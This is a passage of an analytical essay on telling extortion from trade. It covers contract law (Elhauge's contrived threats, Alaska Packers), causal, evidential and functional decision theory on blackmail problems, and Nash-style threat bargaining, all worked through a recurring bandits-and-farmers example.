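Another participant tried to explain this reaction without a moral baseline, by asking what the passer-by would have done if he had seen no one who might respond to an incentive. Under this test, a decent man's demand is extortion because he would have jumped in anyway, while the demand of a man who did not care about children is trade because he would have walked on. The test gives the right answer for a parent trying to predict whether the child will be saved, but it has the unpleasant result that a callous man's demand is more innocent than a decent man's.

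Elhauge objects that Nozick never says what is morally required. Some people believe it is always wrong to break a contract, and if they are right, every threat to break one would be impermissible. Elhauge also argues that the moral baseline matters only when the harm would have happened anyway, and that forbidding a deal in those cases hurts the victim. If a law prevented the farmers of case C from paying, they would lose 100 sacks instead of 50.

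That is a good reason to let the farmers pay, but the bandits may still have done wrong by making the demand. Nozick's baseline could be the better one for deciding whether to punish them.

Property rights would not have given a firmer baseline in the Cuban missile crisis, because the two sides would have disagreed about the rights for the same reasons that they disagreed about the missiles. One commenter suggested assigning rights so that people do not have to negotiate merely to undo a bad assignment. He argued that if the Soviet Union had a right to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, the Americans would have to bargain for their removal, and everyone could see in advance that the missiles would be removed. Others denied that this was clear in advance, and one of them cited the precedent of Turkey, where the Americans had missiles.

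The history of a demand can matter as well. In another LessWrong example, a photographer takes pictures of an adulterous couple and offers to sell them the photos for a large sum. This looks like plain blackmail, but if the couple wandered into a picture he was taking of somebody else, he might say he is charging a fee for suppressing it. Or he may spend his evenings where affairs often happen, hoping for extra cash.

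In the last version of the example, no photographer chooses his spot with blackmail in mind. Those who work elsewhere cannot make a living, so they change jobs until only the ones near the hotels are left. Looking at any one photographer's plans would not reveal that the couples' payments keep photographers there. If couples never paid, these photographers would go out of business too, and there would be fewer pictures to sell. By Christiano's test, couples who are known to pay are therefore worse off as a group.

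### Elhauge's contrived threats

Judges face the same question when someone obtains an agreement by saying they will otherwise do something lawful. In 2012 the US Supreme Court struck down a rule that would have taken existing federal Medicaid funding from states that refused to expand the programme, which provides health coverage for poorer Americans. The court called this coercion but did not say where the line between lawful and coercive conditions lay.

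Elhauge calls a threat contrived if the speaker would not have done the threatened act had he been unable to make the threat. If the speaker would have done it anyway, he is giving an uncontrived warning. Elhauge thinks that only contrived threats are coercive, and that the Medicaid threat was contrived because the government would have continued the old funding if it could not have attached the condition.

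He applies the test to *Alaska Packers*, a 1902 federal appeals court case. A group of fishermen agreed in San Francisco to sail to Alaska and fish for a company at 50 dollars for the season plus two cents a salmon. Once there, they said they would stop work and go home unless the company raised the 50 dollars to 100. The company had invested 150,000 dollars in a cannery and could not find other fishermen before the short season ended, so it agreed. The fishermen justified their demand by saying the nets were defective, but the court found nothing wrong with the nets and refused to enforce the new agreement.

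If the fishermen had been unable to demand more money, they would have had little reason to leave. Leaving would have meant losing their wages, paying for the journey home and risking a lawsuit. Elhauge concludes that they would have stayed and fished, so the threat was contrived.

He then supposes instead that another firm in Alaska had offered the fishermen 90 dollars. They would then have walked out whether or not they could bargain with their employer. Telling the company this gives it a chance to keep them for 100 dollars, which it prefers to having no crew, and the fishermen prefer 100 dollars to 90. A court that refused to enforce this agreement would make both sides worse off.

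Elhauge also gives a general proof. Call the original contract C, the changed contract M and the threatened act T. Someone who gives in to a threat prefers C to M, and M to T. The threatener likes M best, but he may prefer C to T or T to C. If he prefers T to C, he would have done T anyway, so preventing the threat would leave both sides with T when both prefer M. If he prefers C to T, preventing the threat keeps the original contract in place.

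The same comparison works for the bandits if C stands for a year without a demand, which is worth 0 to them. A payment is worth 35, and an attack is worth −25 in case A, −5 in case B and 15 in case C. The demands in cases A and B are therefore contrived, while the demand in case C is an uncontrived warning. Elhauge's test includes the journey because he also asks which preparations the speaker would have made if he could not threaten anyone. If a company takes on debts only to make its threat to break a contract more believable, the threat is still contrived even if the company would carry it out. The bandits in case B made the journey for a similar reason.

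Elhauge argues that a ban on contrived threats cannot prevent useful deals, because if a change benefits one side more than it harms the other, the side that wants it can offer a share of the gain as a bonus. The bandits cannot make such an offer, since the farmers lose more from a payment than the bandits gain from the whole trip.

He argues that even people who might make contrived threats would do better under a rule against them. If courts enforced the agreement in *Alaska Packers*, companies would expect fishermen to make such threats again. The companies would offer lower wages from the start and invest less in canneries, so fishermen would earn less.

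A single demand can also be partly contrived. Elhauge discusses an example from a standard summary of American contract law. A supplier has agreed to sell metal castings for 50 cents each, but the price of the metal has gone up, and he refuses to deliver unless the buyer pays 75 cents. Rivals sell the same castings for 55 cents, but with a wait of several months. The supplier might really be unwilling to deliver at 50 cents, but since his rivals charge 55, he would probably accept that too, so his threat to hold out for 75 is contrived.

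The law often forbids blackmail even when the threat is not contrived, so explaining the ban takes a further step. Suppose the photographer asks the couple for 5,000 dollars not to publish his pictures, which no magazine wants. His threat is contrived, because he would have no reason to publish if he could not approach the couple. Forbidding the deal protects the couple's money and deprives nobody else of information.

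Now suppose a magazine has offered him 3,000 dollars for the pictures. He would sell them to the magazine if he could not sell them to the couple, so his warning is uncontrived. If the couple would rather pay 5,000 dollars than see the pictures in print, the deal makes both sides better off. But it also keeps the truth from other people, perhaps including the husband or wife of one of the pair. Elhauge argues that the interests of people outside the deal often outweigh those of the people who made it, and that this is why the law forbids this kind of blackmail too.

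Despite the magazine's offer, the photographer's threat is contrived if he spent 4,000 dollars' worth of time waiting outside the hotel. He would sell the pictures to the magazine for 3,000 dollars once he had them, but he would not have waited there for that amount, so he is like the bandits of case B.

### Objections to the test

The legal scholars Oren Bar-Gill and Omri Ben-Shahar argue that courts should enforce a changed contract whenever the threat behind it was credible. They treat the threat as an unfortunate fact that already exists and ask what would happen if the victim rejected it. Case B shows why this rule is appealing. If a law cancelled every payment to bandits and these bandits came anyway, they would attack, and the farmers would lose the 50 sacks they could have saved by paying.

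Elhauge replies that fewer people would make contrived threats if they knew a court would cancel whatever they gained. He points out that such threats are often credible. The fishermen, for example, could have stopped work one day at a time. Each day without fish would have cost the company so much that the fishermen could expect it to give in, so they had reason to continue even though leaving for good would have hurt them.

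He also finds Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar's rule circular. Suppose an unprofitable threat is worth carrying out only because it builds a reputation that will help the speaker win better contracts later. That reputation is valuable only if courts will enforce those contracts. The threat's credibility then depends on what the courts do, so they cannot use it to decide what they ought to do. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar acknowledge this problem, and they would also make an exception for people who take extra steps to make a threat credible.

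Elhauge's argument is more convincing where aggressors know the courts and fear them. Tyre's farmers live outside the protection of any city-state, so they have no court to cancel payments made to bandits. Their closest substitute is a reputation for never paying, which does not deter bandits who have not heard of it.

It can also be hard to find out what somebody would have done without the threat. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar dispute the court's account of *Alaska Packers*. The fishermen were paid two cents per salmon, so if the nets were defective, they would have caught less and earned less, and might have gone home without making any demand. Elhauge relies on the facts as the court found them. He also defends the general legal practice of looking for an objective reason for the threatened act, such as a better offer or higher costs, because people can fake anger or work themselves into it.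 He accepts that the practice will sometimes penalise people who really would have acted out of anger.

A more basic objection is that there may be no distinction to define. One LessWrong commenter saw no reason in game theory to treat a threat that pushes someone below the status quo differently from any other threat. He suspected that people wanted a definition that would make it rational to resist blackmail, and therefore irrational to attempt it, but he feared that there wasn't one.

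He did not think the status quo itself was hard to define. It is what players who give almost no weight to the future would do if you imagine the same game with longer and longer gaps between moves. Such players would hardly respond to threats or promises, but they would not plan a raid either. The bandits of case C have to spend 15 sacks before they get any loot, so in this game they would stay at home. The status quo would then be peace, but farmers who expected peace could still lose everything.

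Another writer pointed out that by the time someone is blackmailing you, the default can no longer happen. The farmers at the gate can have 50 sacks or none in both case B and case C. He suggested that "blackmail" may be the name people give to a feeling that they should not cooperate, produced by a mental calculation they do not understand, rather than a simple property of the situation. On this view, someone advised not to give in to blackmail still has to decide what counts as blackmail, which is most of the problem.

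A third participant said he wanted a threatener to pick somebody else and a trader to pick him. This is close to Christiano's test, and it explains how two demands can differ even when the target has the same choices at the gate. The bandits in case B will avoid a farm if they know the family will refuse, while those in case C will raid it anyway. But if the bandits have no way of knowing how a family will answer, its refusal cannot affect which farm they visit. The sceptic is then right that the distinction gives that family no reason to treat the two demands differently.

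## What three decision theories tell the target to do

Causal, evidential and functional decision theory have no separate rule for threats. A person who follows any of them works out how things would go after each possible answer to a demand, and gives the answer with the best result on average. She may refuse some demands and give in to others without having to decide whether any of them counts as a threat.

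Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the three theories as versions of one formula. For each answer she could give, the target multiplies the value of each possible outcome by the probability that it would follow from that answer, and adds up the results. The theories differ in how she should imagine giving the answer, and so in how she arrives at those probabilities.

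Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the target picks the answer a with the highest E(V | x, a), the average value V of the outcome she would expect given her observations x and supposing she answers a. Anything that tends to go along with the answer counts, whether or not the answer causes it.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), the target imagines giving an answer and changes only what that answer would cause, leaving the past as it was. The formula becomes E(V | x, do(a)), where "do" is Judea Pearl's notation for setting a variable directly and following its effects.

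Under functional decision theory (FDT), the target treats her answer as the result of a calculation that someone else may also be running. If a blackmailer predicts her answer by working through her reasoning, the prediction must change whenever her answer does. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which show the same sum although neither affects the other. She picks the answer a with the highest expected value, E(V | do(F(x) = a)), where F(x) is the answer her decision procedure gives when she observes x.

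This last formula uses the observation differently. Under EDT and CDT, a farmer who sees bandits at the gate takes their presence as given and considers only outcomes in which they are there. Under FDT, she treats the observation as an input to her decision procedure and considers what would happen if the procedure gave a particular answer to it. One possible result is that the bandits would have foreseen the answer and stayed away.

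### A letter from a blackmailer

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the theories to a blackmail problem that Soares and Benja Fallenstein published earlier. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and her target $1,000,000 each if it came out. She has written a program that, once started, cannot be stopped and will publish the information unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can perfectly predict what the target would do on getting the blackmail letter, and she runs the program only if she predicts payment. The target has received the letter and must decide whether to pay.

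A target who follows CDT reasons that the program is already running, so she can lose either $1,000 or $1,000,000, and she pays. A target who follows EDT also pays, because once she has the letter, paying is associated with the smaller loss. The blackmailer can foresee that both will pay, so she writes to both.

A target who follows FDT refuses to pay, because she compares the outcomes of having a decision procedure that pays and having one that refuses. If her procedure is to pay when she gets such a letter, the blackmailer foresees this and sends one, and she loses 1,000 dollars. If her procedure is to refuse, the blackmailer foresees that too and never runs the program, so no letter comes and she loses nothing.

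In a variation that is not in the paper, publication would earn the blackmailer 500 dollars, perhaps from a magazine, instead of costing her 1,000,000. The target still loses 1,000 dollars by paying and 1,000,000 by refusing. But the blackmailer now gains 1,000 dollars from a target who pays and 500 from one who refuses, so she runs the program whatever she predicts. The FDT target can no longer avoid the letter by being someone who refuses, so she pays to avoid the larger loss, as she would under the other two theories.

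Suppose next that writing the program takes 800 dollars' worth of work. A blackmailer who foresees payment ends up 200 dollars ahead. If she foresees refusal, she doesn't write the program, because writing and running it would leave her 300 dollars behind. The FDT target therefore refuses again, even though a blackmailer who had already written the program would rather run it than not. The letter could have the same wording in all three versions.

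CDT and EDT give the same advice about all of these letters, but they disagree about one that contains no threat. In another problem from the paper, a homeowner has heard a rumour that termites have done 1,000,000 dollars of damage to her house. An honest and perfectly accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He writes to ask her for 1,000 dollars only if the house is sound and she will pay, or if it has termites and she will refuse. The letter explains this.

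Under EDT she pays, because anyone who pays after getting this letter must have a sound house. Under CDT she refuses, because sending money to the predictor cannot remove termites. Under FDT she also refuses, because her answer affects whether the letter comes but not whether the house has termites. A follower of EDT can lose money to someone who has no power to hurt her. If the chance of termites is 10 per cent, a homeowner who pays such letters loses 100,900 dollars on average, and one who refuses loses 100,000.

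*Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) is an exchange published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares and Yudkowsky worked. In it, Soares argues that the homeowner should refuse even with the termite letter in hand. He was answering an unnamed correspondent, who put to him the common view that refusing might be a good plan beforehand but makes no sense once the letter has come. Soares thinks she should reason as if she did not yet know whether her situation was possible. To decide whether to write, the predictor has to imagine her in a sound house, holding the letter. If she would refuse there, the letter would be false, so he cannot send it, and that situation cannot arise.

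### Bandits who can foresee the answer

Suppose the bandits can also foresee perfectly how a family would answer, and that they keep their word after a payment. In case B they would lose 5 sacks by coming to a farm that refuses, so they come only if they foresee payment. With the bandits at the gate, a family that follows CDT or EDT pays, because paying would leave it 50 sacks and refusing would leave it none. A family that follows FDT compares the 50 sacks it would have if it paid with the 100 it would have if it refused, because bandits who foresaw a refusal would have stayed at home. It therefore refuses, and the bandits don't come.

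The same reasoning applies in case A if the chief has sworn to burn every farm that refuses. Without the oath, the bandits would ride away after a refusal, so a family can refuse under any of the theories. In case C the bandits gain 15 sacks even from a farm that refuses, so they come whether or not they foresee a refusal. The FDT family then has the same choice as the others, to keep 50 sacks by paying or none by refusing, so it pays.

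| Theory the family follows | Case A, no oath | Case A, with the oath | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT or EDT | Refuses, keeps 100 | Pays, keeps 50 | Pays, keeps 50 | Pays, keeps 50 |
| FDT | Refuses, keeps 100 | Refuses, keeps 100 | Refuses, keeps 100 | Pays, keeps 50 |

Under Christiano's test, a demand is extortion if being known to pay makes you worse off. If the bandits predict perfectly, an FDT family refuses exactly the demands that count as extortion by this test. If the bandits make mistakes, the demands it refuses no longer match the test exactly.

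Suppose that in case B the bandits visit only the farms they expect to pay, and let q be the probability that they correctly predict a family's answer. A family that would refuse keeps all 100 sacks if the bandits predict correctly and loses everything if they don't, so it expects 100q sacks. A family that would pay hands over 50 sacks if the bandits predict correctly and keeps all 100 if they wrongly stay away, so it expects 100 − 50q. Refusing is better only if q is above two thirds. At 90 per cent accuracy, a refusing family expects 90 sacks and a paying one 55. At 60 per cent, refusing yields an expected 60 sacks and paying 70, so an FDT family pays. A family known to pay would still attract the bandits, so the demand is still extortion by Christiano's test. In case C, refusing leaves the family with nothing and paying leaves it with 50 sacks, however accurate the predictions are.

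The threshold is higher when the bandits demand less, because refusing then saves less. For a demand of d sacks, the threshold is 100/(100 + d), so if the bandits want only 10 sacks, they must be right more than ten times in eleven for refusing to be worthwhile.

Yudkowsky and Soares do a similar calculation for their blackmailer, who demands 1,000 dollars and can do 1,000,000 dollars of harm. They suppose that she writes to everyone who would pay and to the 0.09 per cent of refusers whom she wrongly expects to pay. Refusing then costs 900 dollars on average and paying costs 1,000, so the FDT target refuses even after getting a letter. The two costs are equal at an error rate of 0.1 per cent. The paper gives 0.011 per cent as a rate at which the target would pay, but refusing would then cost only 110 dollars on average. This looks like a slip for 0.11 per cent, at which refusing would cost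 1,100.

Bandits who know that their predictions are unreliable may ignore them. In case B the trip is worth making whenever the chance of payment is above one in eight. Suppose half the farms in the district pay and the bandits' predictions are right 80 per cent of the time. Then one in five of the farms they expect to refuse will pay, so those farms are worth visiting too. The bandits will visit every farm unless their accuracy is above 87.5 per cent, so below that level refusing does not deter them.

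In case A with the oath, the bandits lose 25 sacks on a wasted raid instead of 5, so at 80 per cent accuracy they avoid the farms they expect to refuse. An FDT family here would therefore refuse in case A and pay in case B. In case B, the loot reduces the bandits' loss when they wrongly expect a farm to pay, though it is not enough by itself to bring them.

How the bandits predict matters as well as how often they are right. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) discusses this for Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if she expects you to leave behind a second box containing a thousand. FDT applies most clearly if she has an accurate model of your decision procedure. What it recommends is less clear if she sorts people into categories and predicts from what others in your category did. Their decision procedures may not have been like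 yours, so it is unclear whether you should imagine their choices changing along with yours.

Real bandits probably predict by category. A chief may expect this family to pay because he has heard that hill farmers do, without having worked through the family's own reasoning. If the neighbours whose payments created that reputation reason as the family does, the family can treat their decisions and its own as the result of one calculation. If they paid out of panic, the family's decision has no bearing on what the chief expects, and in case B the family should pay under FDT as well.

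Most cases will fall somewhere between those two. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog argues that FDT recommends nothing unless the predictor runs an exact simulation. A decision procedure is a mathematical function, so supposing that it gave a different result is like supposing that a sum came out differently. He sees no way to say what a similar function would do in that impossible situation. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general method for finding out what depends on a decision procedure, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory, though they add that people seem to manage such reasoning in practice. The two-thirds threshold calculated above rests on the assumption that the bandits' predictions depend on the family's answer in the right way.

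### Binding oneself in advance

A family that follows CDT can do as well as an FDT family in case B if it acts before the bandits choose where to go. Suppose that in spring it gives a neighbour a bond worth 60 sacks, which the neighbour keeps if the family ever pays bandits like those in case B. The family would now lose more by paying at the gate than by being raided, so it would refuse. Bandits who foresee this stay at home. CDT recommends the bond because it causes the bandits to stay away, so the family can expect to end up with 100 sacks instead of 50. The family would exclude bandits like those in case C from the bond's terms, since no bond would keep them away.

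Yudkowsky and Soares agree that people who follow CDT or EDT would pay to bind themselves in advance to refuse a blackmailer. They object that binding takes foresight and money, whereas a follower of FDT can refuse when the time comes. They also think it counts against CDT that it advises people to stop using it for future problems of this kind. Some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept this consequence and hold that it can be rational to bind yourself now against a choice that will be rational later.

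A target may be able to commit to refusing without a bond. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that readers make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Its example is a near-perfect predictor who knows an embarrassing secret and could demand 100 dollars to keep it. Making the threat without being paid would leave him slightly worse off, so he makes it only if he expects payment. Both sides in the debate agree that you should commit to refusing beforehand if you can. Somebody who makes the general commitment will then act much as FDT recommends, without having to believe that her answer today determines a prediction made yesterday.

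In a LessWrong discussion of *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a reader used a similar idea to question an argument for FDT about whether you could trust a follower of CDT alone in your house. The reader said that if a person can bind himself not to steal by deciding to follow FDT, he should also be allowed to bind himself in other ways. Comparisons between the theories often depend on whether these other commitments are allowed. An FDT family does better than a CDT family that cannot commit itself, but its advantage is much smaller over a CDT family that can.

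FDT keeps some advantage, because the CDT family has to commit itself in time. Suppose the bandits sent a scout last autumn and the family bound itself this spring. The bond cannot change what the scout reported. Under CDT the family would want an exception for bandits who rely on that report, because refusing them would lose 50 sacks and keep nobody away. Under FDT it would refuse even these bandits, provided the scout had predicted its answer by following its reasoning. The forum post argues that people can ignore this difference, since hardly anyone has predicted them that closely. That seems right for farmers, since the bandits' scout has probably only counted the sacks and talked to the neighbours.

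### Refusing after the letter has come

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a journal, which rejected it. He published an edited version of his report in *On Functional Decision Theory* and explained why he thought the theory itself was wrong. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) later presented FDT in the *Journal of Philosophy*.

Schwarz asks you to imagine having done something that would ruin you if it came out. A blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. She predicts people extremely well but sometimes makes mistakes, so she may write to someone who would refuse. You are certain that you will never be in a similar position again, so refusing cannot protect you from anyone else. FDT says you should still refuse, because people who would refuse seldom get such letters. Schwarz replies, "How is that even relevant? You are being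 blackmailed." His point is that you can no longer avoid getting the letter.

Schwarz calls the recommendation insane, but concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts. He disputes the claim that followers of FDT do better. Suppose the bandits in case B are right 90 per cent of the time and act on their predictions. Among a hundred families that would refuse to pay, ninety keep their whole harvest and ten lose everything, which leaves 9,000 sacks between them. A hundred families that would pay have 5,500 sacks between them. Yudkowsky and Soares would compare these totals, but Schwarz would rather compare people who face the same choice, however they came to face it. Each of the ten families that refused when threatened ended with nothing and could have kept 50 sacks by paying.

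In 2022 a commenter named James objected that Schwarz had misdescribed FDT, because a follower of the theory will pay a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. Schwarz agreed, but said that the follower would still refuse to pay some very reliable blackmailers even 1 dollar. Schwarz is right about the arithmetic. If ruin would cost you 100,000 dollars, FDT recommends refusing to pay 1 dollar whenever the blackmailer writes to fewer than one in 100,000 of the people who would refuse, though this also means that people like Schwarz's unlucky refuser would be very rare.

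The philosopher William MacAskill devised a case in which such bad luck is almost impossible, and Bentham's Bulldog relies on it heavily. You must take one of two open boxes. The right one is empty, but taking it costs 100 dollars. The left one is free, but you can see a bomb in it that will burn you to death. A predictor who is wrong once in a trillion trillion predictions put the bomb there because she expected you to choose the right box. You are the last person alive, so nobody will learn from your choice. FDT recommends the left box, since people who would take it almost always find it empty and save 100 dollars. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this is plainly wrong for someone who knows exactly what each box will do.

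In a reply under Schwarz's review, a LessWrong reader suggested that the person holding the letter may be only the version of you that the blackmailer imagines in order to predict your answer. In that case you lose nothing by refusing, and you save the real you from getting a letter. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that no choice of his could make him hypothetical. The reader's argument has some force if the predictor runs a simulation detailed enough that it could have thoughts, but little if the predictor is a bandit chief, because his rough idea of the family can't think.

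Much of this dispute seems to be about which choice the theory is supposed to guide. Everyone can accept that a family choosing a policy in spring should choose to refuse case B bandits who predict well, and that a family that meets such bandits anyway loses 50 sacks by sticking to the policy. The forum post on commitment proposes calling it irrational to stick to the policy at that point, but doing so anyway out of loyalty to one's earlier self. This is consistent with Schwarz's judgement about the letter and still gives a reason to become the sort of person who refuses.

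Schwarz prefers to get the benefits of refusal by changing what people care about. If a blackmailer's target is proud enough to prefer ruin to surrender, refusing is his best choice under CDT, and a blackmailer who knows this leaves him alone. James objected that this confuses a person's goals with the strategy for reaching them.

Pride also has a drawback for the farmers. Suppose a family values defying bandits as much as 60 sacks of grain. It will refuse in all three cases, and bandits who know this will stay away in cases A and B. In case C they come anyway, and the family loses its whole harvest, while an FDT family would pay and keep half. To do equally well, the proud family would have to resent only the bandits who came for the payment, not those who came for the barn.

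### Iran and other real adversaries

In the examples so far, the aggressor predicts well and the target knows what the aggressor wants. *Iran and FDT*, a 2026 LessWrong post, argues that real conflicts are different. It considers Iran the state that comes closest to never giving in to threats, and blames that policy for much of the damage to Iran from sanctions and bombing.

The post argues that refusal deters only an opponent who weighs costs and benefits as a single rational actor. American administrations change every four to eight years, and a new one may convince itself that Iran will fold. Iran then has to absorb the punishment, and its past refusals lose some of their deterrent value. The post also says that Iran's adversaries have real interests in its nuclear programme and regional allies, and are not merely inventing harms to extract concessions, so both sides might do better by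 compromising.

These two complaints correspond to a low value of q and to case C, where refusing does badly in the calculations above. The post adds that Iran never chose its position as a strategy. Revolutionary ideology and the memory of the 1953 coup make concessions dangerous for the ruling faction. This doesn't necessarily weaken the deterrent, because opponents care whether Iran will refuse, not why. But like the proud family, a government that can't risk being seen to concede can't make an exception when the other side would gain from attacking anyway.

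A commenter asked people to stop claiming that FDT tells you never to give in to threats. The commenter says it recommends refusing only against "sufficiently good simulators whose behavior depends on their simulation of you", which the commenter thinks almost never applies. The rule against ever giving in belongs to the fictional world of *Planecrash*. The paper supports the commenter's reading of FDT, since its target pays once the blackmailer makes enough mistakes.

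However, this defence weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that resistance to extortion is one of FDT's practical advantages. They say that problems involving imperfect predictors are common, but if good simulators are as rare as the commenter thinks, a follower of FDT will usually answer real demands just as a follower of CDT would.

Iran's record may not be evidence about FDT. In *An interesting strategy, which seems related to FDT’s prescription to ignore threats*, a LessWrong discussion of China under Mao, a commenter points out that ordinary game theory can explain how a state deters threats by convincing others that it won't give in. The reputation causes the deterrence, so a government that followed CDT would have the same reason to build one. We also can't tell from Iran's losses alone whether refusing was a mistake, because we can't observe the threats that its reputation may have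 deterred.

The post is more convincing when it says that poor prediction and real interests can occur together. If case B bandits predict perfectly, a family that has to give every band the same answer should start paying once half of all bands are case C. If case B bandits act on their predictions but are right only 90 per cent of the time, the threshold falls to about 41 per cent, and at 80 per cent accuracy it falls to about 29 per cent.

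## How much to pay when the aggressor could take something anyway

Under all three decision theories, the family in case C should pay, but that doesn't settle whether 50 sacks is a reasonable amount. An attack would gain these bandits 30 sacks and leave the family with none, so the bandits would prefer any payment above 30 sacks to fighting, and the family would prefer any payment below 100 to being attacked.

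The bandits demand 50 sacks, and they could get 30 sacks' worth by attacking. The other 20 are their share of what the two sides save by not fighting. A fight would waste 70 sacks, since nobody gets the 55 that the bandits fail to carry off, and the bandits lose another 15 in the fighting. In case B, the bandits could gain 10 of the 50 by force, and the other 40 are for avoiding the waste. In case A, an attack gains them nothing, so the whole demand depends on the farmers' wish to avoid a fire.

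To work out a price, bargaining theorists start from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets without a deal, and then ask how the parties should share what a deal would add. In case C, a deal adds 70 sacks. If the bandits and farmers split those evenly, the farmers pay 30 + 35 = 65 sacks and keep 35, so by that standard the bandits are asking for too little.

### Choosing threats before bargaining

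John Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extends his earlier theory of bargaining to situations where the parties can threaten each other. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, describe the case where the parties can pay each other in something like money. Each player first declares what he will do if the talks break down. The disagreement point is what the two would get if both did what they declared. They then cooperate to produce the largest possible total and share the gain over the disagreement point equally.

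Let s be the largest total, and let a and t be what the aggressor and the target would get if the talks failed. The aggressor ends up with a + (s − a − t)/2, which equals s/2 + (a − t)/2. Only the difference between a and t matters, so the aggressor looks for the threat that maximizes a − t, and the target looks for the one that minimizes it.

At the gate, s is 100. An attack would give the bandits v and the farmers nothing, so the payment is 50 + v/2, or 45 sacks in case A, 55 in case B and 65 in case C. Equivalently, the target pays half the difference between the target's loss from an attack and the aggressor's. In case A, the farmers would lose 100 sacks and the bandits 10. The bandits in that case would get nothing by threatening only to ride away, so they do better to threaten a fire, even though starting it would leave them worse off.

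The farmers can choose a threat too. Suppose that in case C they can burn the barn as soon as an attack begins. The bandits would then take nothing and still lose 15 in the fighting, so the payment falls from 65 sacks to 42.5. The farmers lose all their grain in an attack either way, so burning the barn makes them no worse off.

Kohlberg and Neyman use a small game to show how non-credible threats can affect a deal. One player can act normally, which gives her 1 and the other player 5, or ruin things so that both get nothing. If they could not make deals, she would act normally, and game theorists would dismiss any threat to do otherwise. Under Nash's solution each player gets 3, so the other player pays her 2 because of a threat she would not want to carry out. In a second version, the other player can make her lose 1 if she carries out the threat, and her share falls to 2.5.

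The aggressor's own costs can reduce the payment to zero. The blackmailer in Yudkowsky and Soares's problem would lose 1,000,000 dollars by publishing, as much as her target would. Nash's formula gives her half the difference between their losses, which is zero, although a target who follows CDT would pay her the 1,000 dollars she asks for.

In *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011), Kalai and Kalai derive the same payments differently. They split a game with payoffs A and B into a cooperative game, in which both players get (A + B)/2, and a competitive game, in which the first player gets (A − B)/2 and the second loses the same amount. The original game's value to each player is their highest possible payoff in the cooperative game plus their payoff in the competitive game when both play it as well as they can. In a longer paper, *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2011),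 they call this the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value.

Their example is two hot-dog sellers in a beach town. Each day the beach has 200 customers and the airport has 80. The first seller makes 3 dollars per customer and the second makes 1 dollar, and if they choose the same place they share the customers equally. Without an agreement, both go to the beach and make 300 and 100 dollars. If the second seller went to the airport, they would make 680 dollars in total, but he would earn only 80 of it. Splitting the 680 evenly would give each seller 340. In the competitive game, both go to the beach, and the first seller wins 100 dollars while the second loses 100. Adding these amounts to the even split gives coco values of 440 for the first seller and 240 for the second, so the first pays the second 160 dollars to go to the airport.

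The sellers in this example don't have to threaten anything, since each would go to the beach anyway, so they are more like the bandits of case C than those of case A. But the coco value for the bandits is 50 + v/2 in every case, whether or not the attack is profitable. An extra sack of loot raises the payment by half a sack, and so does cutting the cost of burning a field by one sack.

Kalai and Kalai derive the coco value from five conditions, one of which is that giving a player an additional option must never reduce what that player gets. They reason that an arbitrator should at least not punish people for revealing what they can do, since an extra option may increase the total. This makes sense for hot-dog sellers who discover a third place to park, but it's less attractive when the extra option is to destroy something. The bandits in case A get 45 sacks because they can burn the crop,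 even though burning it adds nothing to the total. If they could only ride away, they would get nothing.

The theory also assumes that both sides can make binding agreements and that they care only about average payoffs. The second assumption does not hold for a family that will starve on 35 sacks.

Still, the formula may be a good estimate of what power is worth to someone willing to abuse it. Kohlberg and Neyman use their many-player version to value a public official's authority to grant building permits, with bribery in mind. An investigator could use an estimate of the bribe whether or not builders ought to pay it.

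### Starting from what a known refuser would get

Harsanyi and Selten, whom Kalai and Kalai quote, distinguished between variable and fixed threats. With variable threats, each party can choose how to retaliate if there is no agreement and commit to doing so. With fixed threats, the situation determines what happens without an agreement. Nash's 1953 theory is about variable threats, and 50 + v/2 is the right payment only if the bandits are committed to attacking.

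A second method starts from what would happen to a family known to refuse. In cases A and B the bandits leave such a family alone. No deal could improve on that for both sides, so the payment is zero. In case C the disagreement point is still a raid, and an even split again gives 65. A family that follows FDT and faces perfect predictors would also pay only in case C, though FDT alone does not determine how to split the 70 sacks.

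The two methods differ because in cases A and B the bandits would attack only as part of a plan to get paid. Under Nash's method, it doesn't matter why they would attack, provided they have committed to attacking. The payments under Nash's method change little if the calculation starts at camp instead of at the gate. Suppose the bandits send a messenger ahead to threaten an attack. Attacking would now leave them with −25, −5 or 15 sacks, because they would still have to make the journey, and the payments would each fall by 7.5 sacks, to 37.5, 47.5 and 57.5.

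In the LessWrong post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Alex Appel argues against Nash's choice of disagreement point. If you can hurt someone at no cost to yourself, and he would pay 1,000 dollars to avoid it, the coco value lets you demand 500 dollars from him. People who divided their gains this way would have a reason to keep inventing worse ways to hurt each other, even if they never used them.

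Appel blames the condition that an extra option must never hurt the player who has it. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and each wants the other to swerve. If your car had no steering wheel, a sensible opponent would swerve. Adding a steering wheel lets him demand that you swerve some of the time, so the extra option makes you worse off. Similarly, you might pay a lot to someone who was bound to hurt you through no choice of his own, but refuse to pay someone who could leave you alone.

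Appel instead proposes a disagreement point that both sides would actually choose if the talks failed, with neither trying to look dangerous. They would then split the gain evenly, as before. If the bandits are choosing whether to set out, the payments in the three cases are 0, 0 and 65. If they are already at the gate, the payments are 0, 55 and 65, because the bandits in case B would now rather attack than leave. Appel admits that many games have more than one suitable disagreement point, and that the idea is hard to extend to larger groups. The bandit example is simpler because the bandits have one best reply to a refusal in each case.

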